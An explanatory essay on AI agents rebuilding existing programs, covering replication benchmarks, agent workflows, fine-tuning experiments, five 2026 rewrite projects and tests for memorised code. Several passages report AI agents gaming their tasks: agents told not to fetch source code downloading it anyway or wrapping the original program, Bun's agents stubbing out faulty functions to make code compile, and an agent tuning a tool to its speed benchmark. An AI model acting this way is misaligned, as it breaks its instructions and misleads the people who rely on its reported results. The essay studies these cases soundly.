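Most of the benefit probably comes from the reviews. The researchers varied the number of rounds for a fine-tuned version of the same model, which scored 42.84% in plain Claude Code. Separating analysis from coding, with one round of implementation and no review, raised the score only to 43.49%. Three rounds, which include two reviews, raised it to 54.13%, and five rounds raised it to 56.25%. SpecFirst gained more from separation alone, perhaps because its coding agent could still consult the original program.

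The 20.8-point gain may also be partly due to a weak starting point. An older model of the same size, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 37.98% in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, although on a larger machine and with room for more text. Claude Code also summarises long histories, which risks losing details, as it does in MirrorCode's scaffold.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such summaries directly in *Beyond the Model*. They added one component at a time to mini-SWE-agent and ran each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with two models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Compressing the history cut the tokens read by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Better tools for reading and editing files raised the scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. The largest gains from a single addition, 5.9 and 4.5 points, came from helper agents that analysed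 the original program's behaviour, compared the replica with the original and checked the submission. General-purpose helpers with roles such as architecture design lowered the scores.

More probing isn't always better. Hu and colleagues found that in one run on the data processor jq, Qwen3.7-Max in plain mini-SWE-agent probed the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. It had spent its probes on small details without covering the main features. With all the components added, the model probed 43 times and passed 68%. On the calendar program calcurse, adding the components was accompanied by an increase from 3 probes to 45, and the score rose from 62% to 75%.

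The evidence is mixed on which models benefit most from an elaborate workflow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already passed 57.68% of the tests in Claude Code, and Program-Agent raised its score by only 1.29 points, which suggests that stronger models need such a workflow less. But when Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with the more complex OpenCode on a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode. The results may differ because OpenCode relies on the model to use its tools well, while Program-Agent forces every model through the same steps, including checks that a weak model may not do on its own.

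### The case for replication training

Training could build good habits into the model, so that a workflow would not have to impose them on every run. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposed *replication training* in June 2025, almost a year before ProgramBench. A model would try to copy an existing program from a detailed specification, and an automatic grader would score its attempts, using the original program as the source of right answers. Reinforcement learning would then make the more successful behaviour more likely.

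Barnett and colleagues argue that copying existing software could relieve a shortage of tasks for reinforcement learning. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. The group estimates that a developer would need about a thousand times as much, or roughly 6,000 years of work, to use as much computing on reinforcement learning as leading developers use on the earlier stage of learning from text. Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, but the internet is full of finished software to copy. Copying a large program would also teach a model to follow precise instructions, recover from its mistakes and keep going for a long time.

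Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take a lot of engineering effort and that exact copying is rare in everyday programming. They also doubt that the method would lead to the full automation of labour. They expect it to produce systems that can complete complex projects from precise designs but lack broader abilities such as high-level management. Their earlier *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) lists work that is hard to grade automatically, such as following a customer's vague instructions or writing code that is easy to maintain. Replication avoids the grading problem by leaving this work out, so a model trained this way wouldn't practise it.

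All three wrote for Mechanize, a startup that develops simulated work environments, benchmarks and training data, and their proposal ends with an advertisement for engineers to build such environments. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in and around this industry, report that contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Mechanize therefore stood to profit if AI developers accepted the argument. Its forecast of a sudden leap in ability deserves more caution than the observation that software is plentiful, although the financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a forum post, mocks the expectation that better environments will soon make reinforcement learning far more effective.

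Barnett and colleagues describe grading as a simple check of whether the copy behaves identically to the original. But Barber and Denain explain that a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score, and the people they spoke to wanted at least 2% or 3% of attempts to succeed. With all-or-nothing grading, the models of May 2026 would have learned nothing from the ProgramBench tasks, because every attempt failed. A developer would have to start with easier programs or give credit for each test passed.

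### Two training experiments

The two published experiments use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate recordings of another model at work. This method is simpler than the reinforcement learning that Mechanize proposed. The experiments show whether practice at replication helps, but not whether reinforcement learning would produce the leap that Mechanize predicted.

*MindForge* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), by the group that built SpecFirst, prepared training tasks from 562 open-source programs that aren't in ProgramBench. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 1,001 recordings that ended in a program that compiled. They didn't test whether those programs behaved correctly. Training on 973 of these recordings raised the share of ProgramBench's tests that Qwen3.6-27B passed from 37.98% to 49.51%. The trained model did better than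 the original on 152 tasks and worse on 43.

Training mostly made the model more thorough. Its commands ran 58% of the reference program's code, up from 49%, and it was more likely to edit its own code straight after finding a fault. Before training, when replicating the secure-login program dropbear, it noticed that its help text was wrong and worked out the fix, but didn't make the fix until about 30 actions after the first failure. More than half of those actions repeated the same help command. But the added thoroughness raised average token use to 58 million per task, 5.7 times as many as before.

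ProgramGym is a larger collection, with 1,648 environments and 665,512 tests. By the researchers' measure of size, 1,492 of the programs are easy and only five are hard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the recordings, and this time the researchers used the tests to filter them. In Claude Code, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 34.87% to 42.84%.

In both experiments, the trained model still scored well below its teacher. MindForge closed 43% of the gap with GLM-5.2, which scored 64.60%, and ProgramGym closed 35% of the gap with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The starting models, teachers and scaffolds all differ, so we can't conclude from these results that MindForge's data are better.

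### Combining the two

Yang, Bao and colleagues also ran their fine-tuned model in Program-Agent, so the effects of workflow and training can be compared on one model:

| Qwen3.8-27B, tests passed | Claude Code | Program-Agent | Gain from the workflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 34.87% | 55.71% | 20.84 points |
| After fine-tuning | 42.84% | 56.25% | 13.41 points |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 7.97 points | 0.54 points | |

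The workflow added more than two and a half times as much as the training. If the two gains had added up, the combined score would have been 63.68%. Once the workflow was in place, however, scores with and without training differed by only 0.54 points, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. For the MindForge comparison, which also used 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.3 to 14.7 points, or about three points either side of the result.

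The most likely reason is that the workflow and the training fix the same problem. A model that has learned to keep comparing its replica with the original gains less from a workflow that requires this comparison. The recordings may also have been a poor match for the workflow, because they came from ordinary Claude Code sessions rather than from separate stages of analysis, coding and review. The model might have learned something more useful for the workflow from recordings of Program-Agent runs.

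Without any change to its weights, this model could go from passing about a third of the tests to passing more than half, so much of its apparent lack of programming skill was a failure to organise the work. That conclusion doesn't extend to stronger models, given how little DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained.

### What the average hides

A change can raise the average share of tests passed without producing more usable programs. The table shows how many of the 200 tasks were almost resolved after each change.

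| Change | Tests passed | Tasks almost resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpecFirst, GPT-5.5 | 59.0% → 65.1% | 3 → 13 |
| Program-Agent, Qwen3.8-27B | 34.9% → 55.7% | 7 → 11 |
| Fine-tuning, Qwen3.8-27B | 34.9% → 42.8% | 7 → 3 |
| Fine-tuning and Program-Agent, Qwen3.8-27B | 34.9% → 56.3% | 7 → 9 |
| Program-Agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.7% → 59.0% | 9 → 10 |

ProgramGym's fine-tuning raised the average score by more than SpecFirst did, yet the number of good replicas fell from seven to three. That drop could be chance, but the number of replicas that passed at least 75% of their tests also fell, from 36 to 19. Most of the gain probably came from very bad replicas becoming mediocre. That may be useful early in training, but a user would have been better off with the original model.

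None of the ProgramGym set-ups fully resolved more than one task. Program-Agent gained 20.8 points without producing any more perfect replicas. The small model almost caught up with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on average score, but neither could reliably finish a program.

### Practice at the test

Both training experiments left out ProgramBench's own programs, so the improvements don't come from having seen the answers. But the models practised the same kind of task. MindForge's environments copy ProgramBench's format, and its recordings come from the scaffold used in its evaluation. Training on fewer than a thousand recordings closed most of the gap between a 27-billion-parameter model's 37.98% and the 51.38% that MindForge lists for Claude Opus 4.7, but that probably doesn't mean the model became almost as good a software engineer as Opus 4.7.

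To find out whether the practice had wider benefits, Chen and colleagues tested the MindForge model on seven coding benchmarks that it hadn't trained on:

| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RepoZero-C2Rust | Translate whole projects from C to Rust | 47.0% | 78.0% |
| NL2Repo-Bench, with tests | Write a library from a description | 61.3% | 72.0% |
| NL2Repo-Bench, without tests | The same | 18.9% | 23.5% |
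| DeepSWE | Long tasks in existing code | 1.8% | 15.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix problems in existing code | 45.4% | 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same, in several languages | 62.6% | 67.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in existing code | 68.8% | 73.8% |
| FeatBench | Add features to existing code | 50.1% | 55.1% |

This is evidence of transfer, because every score rose and the researchers found that only 17 of the test tasks came from projects also in the training set. The largest gain was on translating whole projects, which closely resembles replication. Most of the gains on work in existing code were about five points, though the gain on DeepSWE was 14.

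It is less certain that replication caused the improvement. The model was imitating GLM-5.2, a stronger model, and might have picked up the same persistence from recordings of GLM-5.2 fixing bugs. The model had also practised in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold used for all of these tests. A comparison with a model trained on the same number of recordings of some other task would settle the question, but the researchers didn't make one. ProgramGym reports results only for ProgramBench.

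Comparing models over time is difficult because a higher replication score can come from better programming, practice at replication, or both. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that models may depend less on their scaffolds on SWE-bench because developers have trained them on that kind of task. Private test programs, like the three that Epoch AI holds back, keep models from seeing the answers in advance but not from practising on many similar programs.

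An evaluator could check whether a model's replication score rose because of practice on similar tasks by also testing each model on work unlike replication. If only the replication score has jumped since the previous release, practice is the more likely explanation. Outsiders can rarely check the training itself. Barber and Denain report that some developers build their own environments partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

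## Replicas built outside benchmarks

A benchmark fixes the program, the budget and the tests in advance. Outside benchmarks, people choose their own program, step in when the agents get stuck, and sometimes use the result. Their projects therefore provide evidence about speed, missing features and actual use, which benchmarks mostly don't measure.

Five projects from the first half of 2026 have enough published detail to compare. Agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run (Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). Agents at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built a web browser called FastRender (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Cloudflare, which hosts websites, built a substitute for the web framework Next.js (Faulkner, *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*). The fourth project was a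 rewrite of chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses (Corbet 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). The fifth moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

| | C compiler | FastRender | vinext (for Next.js) | chardet 7.0 | Bun in Rust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
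| Date | February | January | February | March | May |
| What the agents had | Test suites, and GCC to compare with | Web standards, sample images | Next.js, its documentation and tests | Design plans, and reportedly some old code | The complete Zig code and tests |
| People's part | One researcher built the tests and the scaffold | None during a run | One engineer set each task and corrected errors | The maintainer designed and reviewed | One engineer monitored the agents and changed their instructions |
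| Scope | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 94% of the Next.js 16 interface | 99 encodings | About 780,000 lines |
| Time and cost | Two weeks, $20,000 | About a week, trillions of tokens | Under a week, $1,100 | About five days | 11 days, $165,000 |
| Test results | 99% on most suites | Screenshots only | Over 2,000 tests in the suite | 98.1% accuracy | All passed |
| Use | Experiment | Experiment | One named government site | Released under the library's own name | Runs inside Claude Code |

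### A C compiler by sixteen agents

Two compilers can turn the same C code into quite different machine instructions, and both are right if the program behaves correctly. The agents' compiler therefore had to accept the same C code as GCC, the established open-source compiler, and produce working programs, including Linux 6.9. Its output didn't have to match GCC's byte for byte.

Carlini ran sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents, each with its own copy of the code and none in charge. An agent claimed a job by writing a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with those of the other agents and deleted the file. A new session then started with no memory of earlier sessions and relied on the notes they had left. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions.

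Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. While an existing test suite still had many separate failures, each agent could work on a different one. Later, each agent took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, and tried to get it to compile. This division of work didn't work for the Linux kernel, because compiling it is one enormous job. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

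Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference for correct compilation. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the script could give some of those files back to GCC and try again, narrowing down the fault. Agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

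The compiler still relied on GCC in two ways. An ordinary PC starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kB for the code that runs there. The new compiler's version was over 60 kB, so it calls GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces, were also still buggy. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Carlini tried hard to remove these and other limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking existing features. Carlini says the compiler isn't yet a drop-in replacement.

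The 99% pass rate also doesn't measure how fast the compiled programs run. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* compared Claude's compiler with GCC on identical virtual machines. mindaslab (2026), summarising the results, reports that Claude's compiler handled every C file in Linux 6.9, but the kernel failed at linking. SQLite compiled correctly but ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than GCC's version. mindaslab mainly blames register spilling, where values are kept in memory instead of in the processor's few fastest storage slots. Spilling alone is unlikely to make a program thousands of times slower, so the highest figures probably have some further cause.

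Other testers found much smaller gaps. Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, compiled a simulator of a simple theoretical computer. Its output was correct in every test, and the simulator ran 2.76 times slower than with GCC's usual optimisations but 12% faster than with none. Carlini had thought the compiler's code was less efficient than even GCC's unoptimised code, so the comparison seems to vary with the program. In April, the hardware website Chips and Cheese ran a standard set of speed tests. According to *Claude's C Compiler makes a mess of benchmarks*, the programs often ran more than 70% slower than with GCC, and one crashed on an Arm processor.

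The code was better received. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed it and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

### Cursor's browser and the dispute over it

Carlini's file locks worked well enough for sixteen agents. When Lin tried locks, twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they held their locks for too long or failed to release them. Without anyone in charge, the agents also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin then gave them separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The only way for a person to intervene in a run was to stop it. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak.

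FastRender's agents worked from the published web standards and compared screenshots of their pages with sample images, rather than copying a single reference program. This is a looser kind of replication than in the other four cases, because a written standard leaves open questions that running a program would settle.

Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" in a post that drew over six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). But when a blogger tried to compile the published code, they got 34 errors (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). The blogger couldn't find a version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 saved, and Cursor had not pointed to one that did.

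Lin had deliberately let the agents save work with small errors in it. Requiring every version to compile would have made the agents wait for each other, and other agents usually fixed the errors within a few versions. That may be a sensible way to run thousands of agents, but anyone who downloads the code may get a broken version.

Within days, Cursor had added build instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them on 19 January and got a working browser. It displayed Google's home page and Willison's own site legibly, with some badly styled buttons and misplaced quotation marks. So the blogger was right about the code Cursor first published, but a later version did work as a browser. It was very limited because JavaScript, which most interactive websites need, was switched off while the agents were still writing that part.

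The claim that the agents built FastRender "from scratch" is also doubtful. They used the Taffy library for two page layout methods, and one agent brought in an existing JavaScript engine because other agents hadn't finished writing one. Lin had not told them how much to write themselves. Willison nevertheless took the obvious display errors as a sign that FastRender wasn't just a wrapper around another browser's engine.

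Engineers who work on browsers and web standards were less impressed. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, formerly of Mozilla, called FastRender "incredibly bloated" and noted that the open-source browsers Ladybird and Servo do much more with about a million lines each. According to Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026), embedding-shapes later directed a single agent to build another basic browser in three days and 20,000 lines. Length is a poor measure of a replica's abilities. Lin wanted to study how large numbers of agents work together, and Cursor never intended people to use FastRender.

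### A substitute for Next.js

Cloudflare wanted people to use vinext. Websites written with Next.js are hard to run on Cloudflare's servers, so vinext provides the same functions and file layout as Next.js on top of Vite, an existing build tool. In principle, developers can switch by changing only one name in their project.

Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude and then assigned one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and its tests, and tried again if anything failed. Some of the tests came from the Next.js project. Claude sometimes wrote plausible code that didn't match what Next.js does, and Faulkner had to correct it regularly.

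Faulkner calls vinext a drop-in replacement, but also says it is experimental and covers 94% of the interface. For example, it couldn't yet generate pages in advance when a developer builds the site, so it is a drop-in replacement only for sites that don't need the missing parts. A team modernising US government websites was an early user and ran it on a beta version of CIO.gov.

Next.js took 7.38 seconds to build a sample site with 33 routes, or page addresses, while vinext took 4.64 seconds with one version of Vite, the tool underneath it, and 1.67 seconds with a newer version. Upgrading Vite saved more time than switching from Next.js to vinext, so Vite's developers probably deserve much of the credit. Faulkner also warns that these figures cover one small site and don't measure how fast it serves visitors.

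### SQLite: passing tests and running fast

The SQLite rewrites show that a replica can return the right answer and still be too slow to be useful. According to AI Minor News (2026), one 576,000-line rewrite in Rust took 20,171 times as long as the original to find rows by their primary key, the unique value that identifies each row. The rewrite read through the whole table, while SQLite uses an index to go almost straight to the right row.

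No user would notice the difference in a table of ten rows. In a table of a million, a search that repeatedly halves the remaining rows takes about twenty comparisons, while reading row by row can take a million. The gap grows with the size of the table, so the ratio of 20,171 applies only to one benchmark. A behavioural test on a small table would pass, because both programs return the same row.

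A smaller project also got some answers wrong. For *building sqlite with a small swarm*, Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote a SQLite-like engine of about 19,000 lines, which passed 282 tests that were also written by AI. The project's author was sure the engine would fail SQLite's official tests, so didn't run them. A reader then pointed out that joining NULL, which stands for a missing value, to "hello" produced "NULLhello", whereas SQLite returns NULL. A model that misunderstands a rule when writing code may well repeat the mistake when writing the tests.

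Measuring speed during development doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent can tune its program to the speed test. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes leaving an agent running for a month to build a tool for searching text patterns, with instructions not to tailor it to the benchmark. The tool became 1.4 times as fast as a leading Rust library on that benchmark, but was ten times slower on some cases from a different collection.

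### chardet and its licence

The dispute over chardet was about the right to publish a replica. Mark Pilgrim released the library in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same licence. The LGPL ruled chardet out of Python's standard library. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for over a decade, wanted the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In early March 2026, he released version 7.0, written with Claude, under the MIT licence. Willison quotes the release notes, which describe it as a drop-in replacement with the same name and interface.

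According to AI Productivity's *Chardet Relicensing Dispute Exposes How AI Rewrites Threaten Open Source*, the work took five days and the library has 130 million downloads a month. A reader of Corbet's article cites release notes claiming that version 7.0 is 30 times faster than version 6.0 and that its accuracy on the project's tests rose from 88.2% to 98.1%. If the accuracy figures are right, the two versions disagree on at least 9.9% of the test cases. Most users will welcome the better guesses, but a benchmark that treats the original's output as correct would count them as failures, and software adapted to the old guesses could behave differently.

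Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, arguing that this was not a clean room because Blanchard knew the old code well, and that using a code generator made no difference. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to ensure new code is independent. Claude had started in an empty repository, with instructions not to base anything on LGPL code, and Blanchard had checked the result with a tool that detects copying. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* gives the average similarity as 0.04%.

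The low similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because, as Corbet points out, a translation of chardet into another language would also score low, and most people would still regard it as derived from the original. Blanchard had accepted a similar point in 2021, when the obstacle to relicensing chardet was that it was based on LGPL code. Corbet adds that Claude looked at the old source at one point, as Willison had noticed, and was surely trained on it.

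The project was therefore tainted by the standard of Compaq's lawyers, but that doesn't prove it broke the licence. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0 to use the LGPL. In a late March comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said nobody had identified any protected material from the old code in the new. Corbet thought the new licence would probably stand unless Pilgrim went to court, and expected others to try the same thing. ShiftMag and Corbet note that releasing the library under a new name would have caused less trouble. However, existing users would then have had to switch, which would have lost the main advantage of a drop-in replacement.

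### Bun and other large rewrites

In the largest production rewrites of 2026, agents had the original source code, as they do in the translation benchmarks. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move it from Zig to Rust because Zig programmers must manage memory by hand, and mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

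Sumner spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, ran a trial on three files, and then put as many as 64 agents to work on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for errors without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. None of the code worked at first, and sorting out the dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner told the agents to make everything compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

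Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on either version. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, with about 1.39 million individual checks. One test failed because it expected an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, which the old version had failed to read. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the whole file. Eventually the full suite passed on every platform, with no tests deleted or skipped, and Sumner merged the new code on 14 May.

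Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One involved a line of code that checks whether a step has worked. Zig always runs this check, but the similar-looking check in Rust runs only during testing and is removed from the released program. The step itself was inside the check, so it was removed too, and a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes broke. Another fault came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. The rewrite had passed more than a million test checks without either fault being found.

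The new version was, however, faster and fixed 128 old bugs. In Sumner's tests, web servers running on it handled 2.8% to 4.8% more requests per second. The database company Prisma ran one script on both versions. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new version never used more than about 118 MiB in 4,096 repetitions.

Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) checked this independently by searching the installed program, and found the names of 563 Rust files. The official release followed on 20 August (Bun, 2026). It included many new features and fixes besides the translation, so not every improvement over the previous release came from the translation.

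Of these cases, Bun is the strongest evidence of a working replacement. It is weaker evidence that agents can discover how a program behaves, because the agents had all the code. They also didn't have to rewrite the whole program. About a fifth of Bun's code was already in C++, and Bun also uses several C and C++ libraries from other projects, including its JavaScript engine.

GitHub completed a rewrite of similar size in September. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes how GitHub moved the software that runs its coding agent to 800,000 lines of production Rust, and says that the company could not have afforded this before agents. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) lists further rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord and argues that AI has changed the economics of such projects.

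### What case reports can establish

A single working compiler shows that agents could write one in February 2026, but not how often they would succeed. Companies have little reason to publicise a rewrite they abandoned, and most of the detailed reports come from companies with a product to promote. Readers would probably hear of the same five successes whether five companies had tried a rewrite or a hundred had.

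Carlini tried the same compiler project with each model in the Claude 4 series and does report some failures. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. These results are useful evidence of progress, but they cover one task and one company's models. Benchmarks are a better guide to success rates because their results include failures.

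It is also hard to tell why the successful projects succeeded. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three requirements: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. Faulkner attributes vinext's success partly to good documentation and an existing test suite. These explanations are plausible, but both come from projects that worked, and some of the failed projects may also have had expert engineers and thorough tests.

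## Whether a replica was rebuilt or copied

Claude had surely seen the old chardet code in training before it wrote the new version. Agents may also have seen the reference programs used in benchmarks, since most are open source. A good replica could therefore mean that an agent worked out how the program behaves, or that it already knew the code.

### Four ways to copy

| Way of copying | Usual safeguard | What can slip through |
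| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the source code | No internet access | Copies left on the agent's machine |
| Submitting a wrapper that runs the original | Scoring where the original is absent | Very little |
| Storing known answers in a table | Held-out tests | Answers to tests that were public before the benchmark existed |
| Recalling the code from training | None | Anything the model remembers |

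Removing every trace of a program's source code is hard. Yang, Lieret and colleagues at first compiled each ProgramBench program on the machine that the agent would later use, then had a model clean up. The model often missed hidden folders and build files, which agents later found. The researchers now compile the program elsewhere and copy over only the finished executable. They also erase the project's version history, which would reveal where the code came from.

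Some evaluators delete every file identical to the original executable before scoring, to stop wrappers, which are submissions that just call the original program. MirrorCode moves the agent's code to a machine that never had the original, which is more robust because it doesn't depend on recognising the file.

Held-out tests rule out a table of stored answers only if the model hasn't seen the tests. About a fifth of ProgramBench's tests come from the original projects, including SQLite and PHP, and MirrorCode takes some of its tests from the same kind of source. The evaluator hides these tests from the agent, but the model may have read them in training, which would give it some idea of which unusual cases matter.

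Evaluators can't remove the code from the model's memory, so they can only look for signs that the model recalled it.

### What agents did with internet access

Before ruling out internet access, Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried allowing it. They told four models not to look for the source code, and had nine AI judges read the record of each run. A run counted as cheating if at least five judges found that the agent had looked up the source or wrapped the original program.

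The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the three stronger models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged runs. Some agents downloaded the project directly. Others installed it through a package manager (a tool that fetches software and its components) and then read the saved code.

The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these three models' tasks, but the figure seems to include every vote that wasn't unanimous. Even reliable judges would often disagree by that measure. If each of nine judges independently made a mistake 5% of the time, at least one would dissent on 37% of tasks.

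The close votes are more troubling because they came from uncertainty about the rules. Sonnet 4.6, working on a program called handlr, read the source of several libraries that handlr uses but not of handlr itself. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. On another task, Sonnet 4.6 read the project's published programming documentation, which four judges called cheating and five didn't. The cheating rates therefore depend partly on how the judges interpreted the rules.

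In his Snorkel AI interview, Yang agreed that the internet is useful to programmers, but he didn't want any doubt about whether a higher score was genuine. With internet access blocked, judges didn't have to decide doubtful cases.

The trials also showed that agents can often tell which program they are copying. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the project behind a journal-keeping program and downloaded its code. The researchers say the model typically identified programs from their help text. An agent without internet access can read the same text, so it can still use whatever it remembers about the project.

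### Signs of memory in the scores

Memorisation has already undermined one major coding benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, partly because material from the benchmark had leaked into training data. But the benchmark's answers are easier to memorise than a whole program, because they are fixes to existing code and so much shorter.

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents replicated several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. It expects the ability to replicate programs to carry over to code that models have never seen.

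The first conclusion is reasonable, but both findings could hold even if memory helped a good deal. Famous, complicated projects may be the most likely to be memorised and the hardest to rebuild. A better test would compare success rates on memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty, but 25 programs are too few to do that well.

Press (2026), one of ProgramBench's developers, notes that models score about zero when such benchmarks first come out, and argues that they would have done better if they had memorised the answers. This is good evidence that the models of May 2026 couldn't recite whole programs. It doesn't rule out partial recall, because a model that remembered half of a program would still fail to resolve it fully, and it doesn't cover later models.

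*Welcome to August 13, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had fully rebuilt nine ProgramBench programs, including SQLite and FFmpeg, two of the largest and best-known in the set. Most of the 200 programs were still unsolved. Recalling the original code would produce this pattern, since a model has probably seen far more of SQLite's code than of an obscure utility's. But SQLite is also very well documented, and the FFmpeg tests run less than half of that program's code, so the pattern could have other causes.

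More direct evidence comes from comparing the agents' code with the originals. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 186 projects from written specifications, with no internet and no original program to run. Overlap with the original code was strongest for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but high overlap by no means guaranteed that a project would work. A model could also do well with less overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol fully resolved 61.2% of the tasks, compared with 51.9% for Opus 4.8.

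Some overlap is also innocent. Two programmers who follow the same specification in the same language will often choose similar names and structures.

### Changing the language

A model that copies code from memory should do worse when it has to write in another language. Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested this by banning each program's original language. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did clearly worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other four models scored about the same.

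The drop for the Opus models could mean that they had relied on remembered code, or just that they write better Rust or Go than Python. The GPT models may have relied on remembered code too, even though they improved. Across all nine models, the share of replicas written in Python rose from 36% to 51%. If Python suits the GPT models, this could have outweighed any loss from not being able to use remembered code.

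The ban also changed less than it seems to, since half of the replicas in the main experiment were already written in a different language from the original. For example, one of GPT-5.5's two perfect versions of cmatrix was in Python, so it can't have been a word-for-word copy of the C code.

MirrorCode's leaderboard allows a similar comparison, because agents replicate most of its programs once in Go and once in Ada. According to unconfirmed figures, Claude Fable 5 scored 64% in the widely used languages and 61% in Ada. With 15 programs and three attempts at each, that gap is one or two runs out of 45. If the figures are right, Fable 5 depends very little on having seen a lot of code in the language it is writing.

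Comparing a model's Go and Ada replicas of a program does not always test whether it remembers the original. Gotree is written in Go, so a model could in principle recite it in Go but not in Ada. Ruff is written in Rust, so a model that remembered it would still have to translate it for both replicas. For programs like ruff, the comparison provides almost no evidence about recall.

Writing the replica in a different programming language rules out verbatim copying, but a model could still reuse a design it remembers. A model that had read the source of `cal` might recall how it stores the 1752 calendar changeover and which function works out the weekday, then write the same program in Ada. It would have skipped much of the investigation that the task is meant to test.

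### What a search for copied text can miss

Searches for memorised text often look for exact matches, so they can miss a copy with a trivial change. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's most likely continuation of one passage matched the book except for an ellipsis in place of a full stop, so an exact search would have missed it. Counting near matches as well revealed significantly more memorised text. The paper's examples are from books, but code is even easier to alter without changing what it does, since a model can rename every variable.

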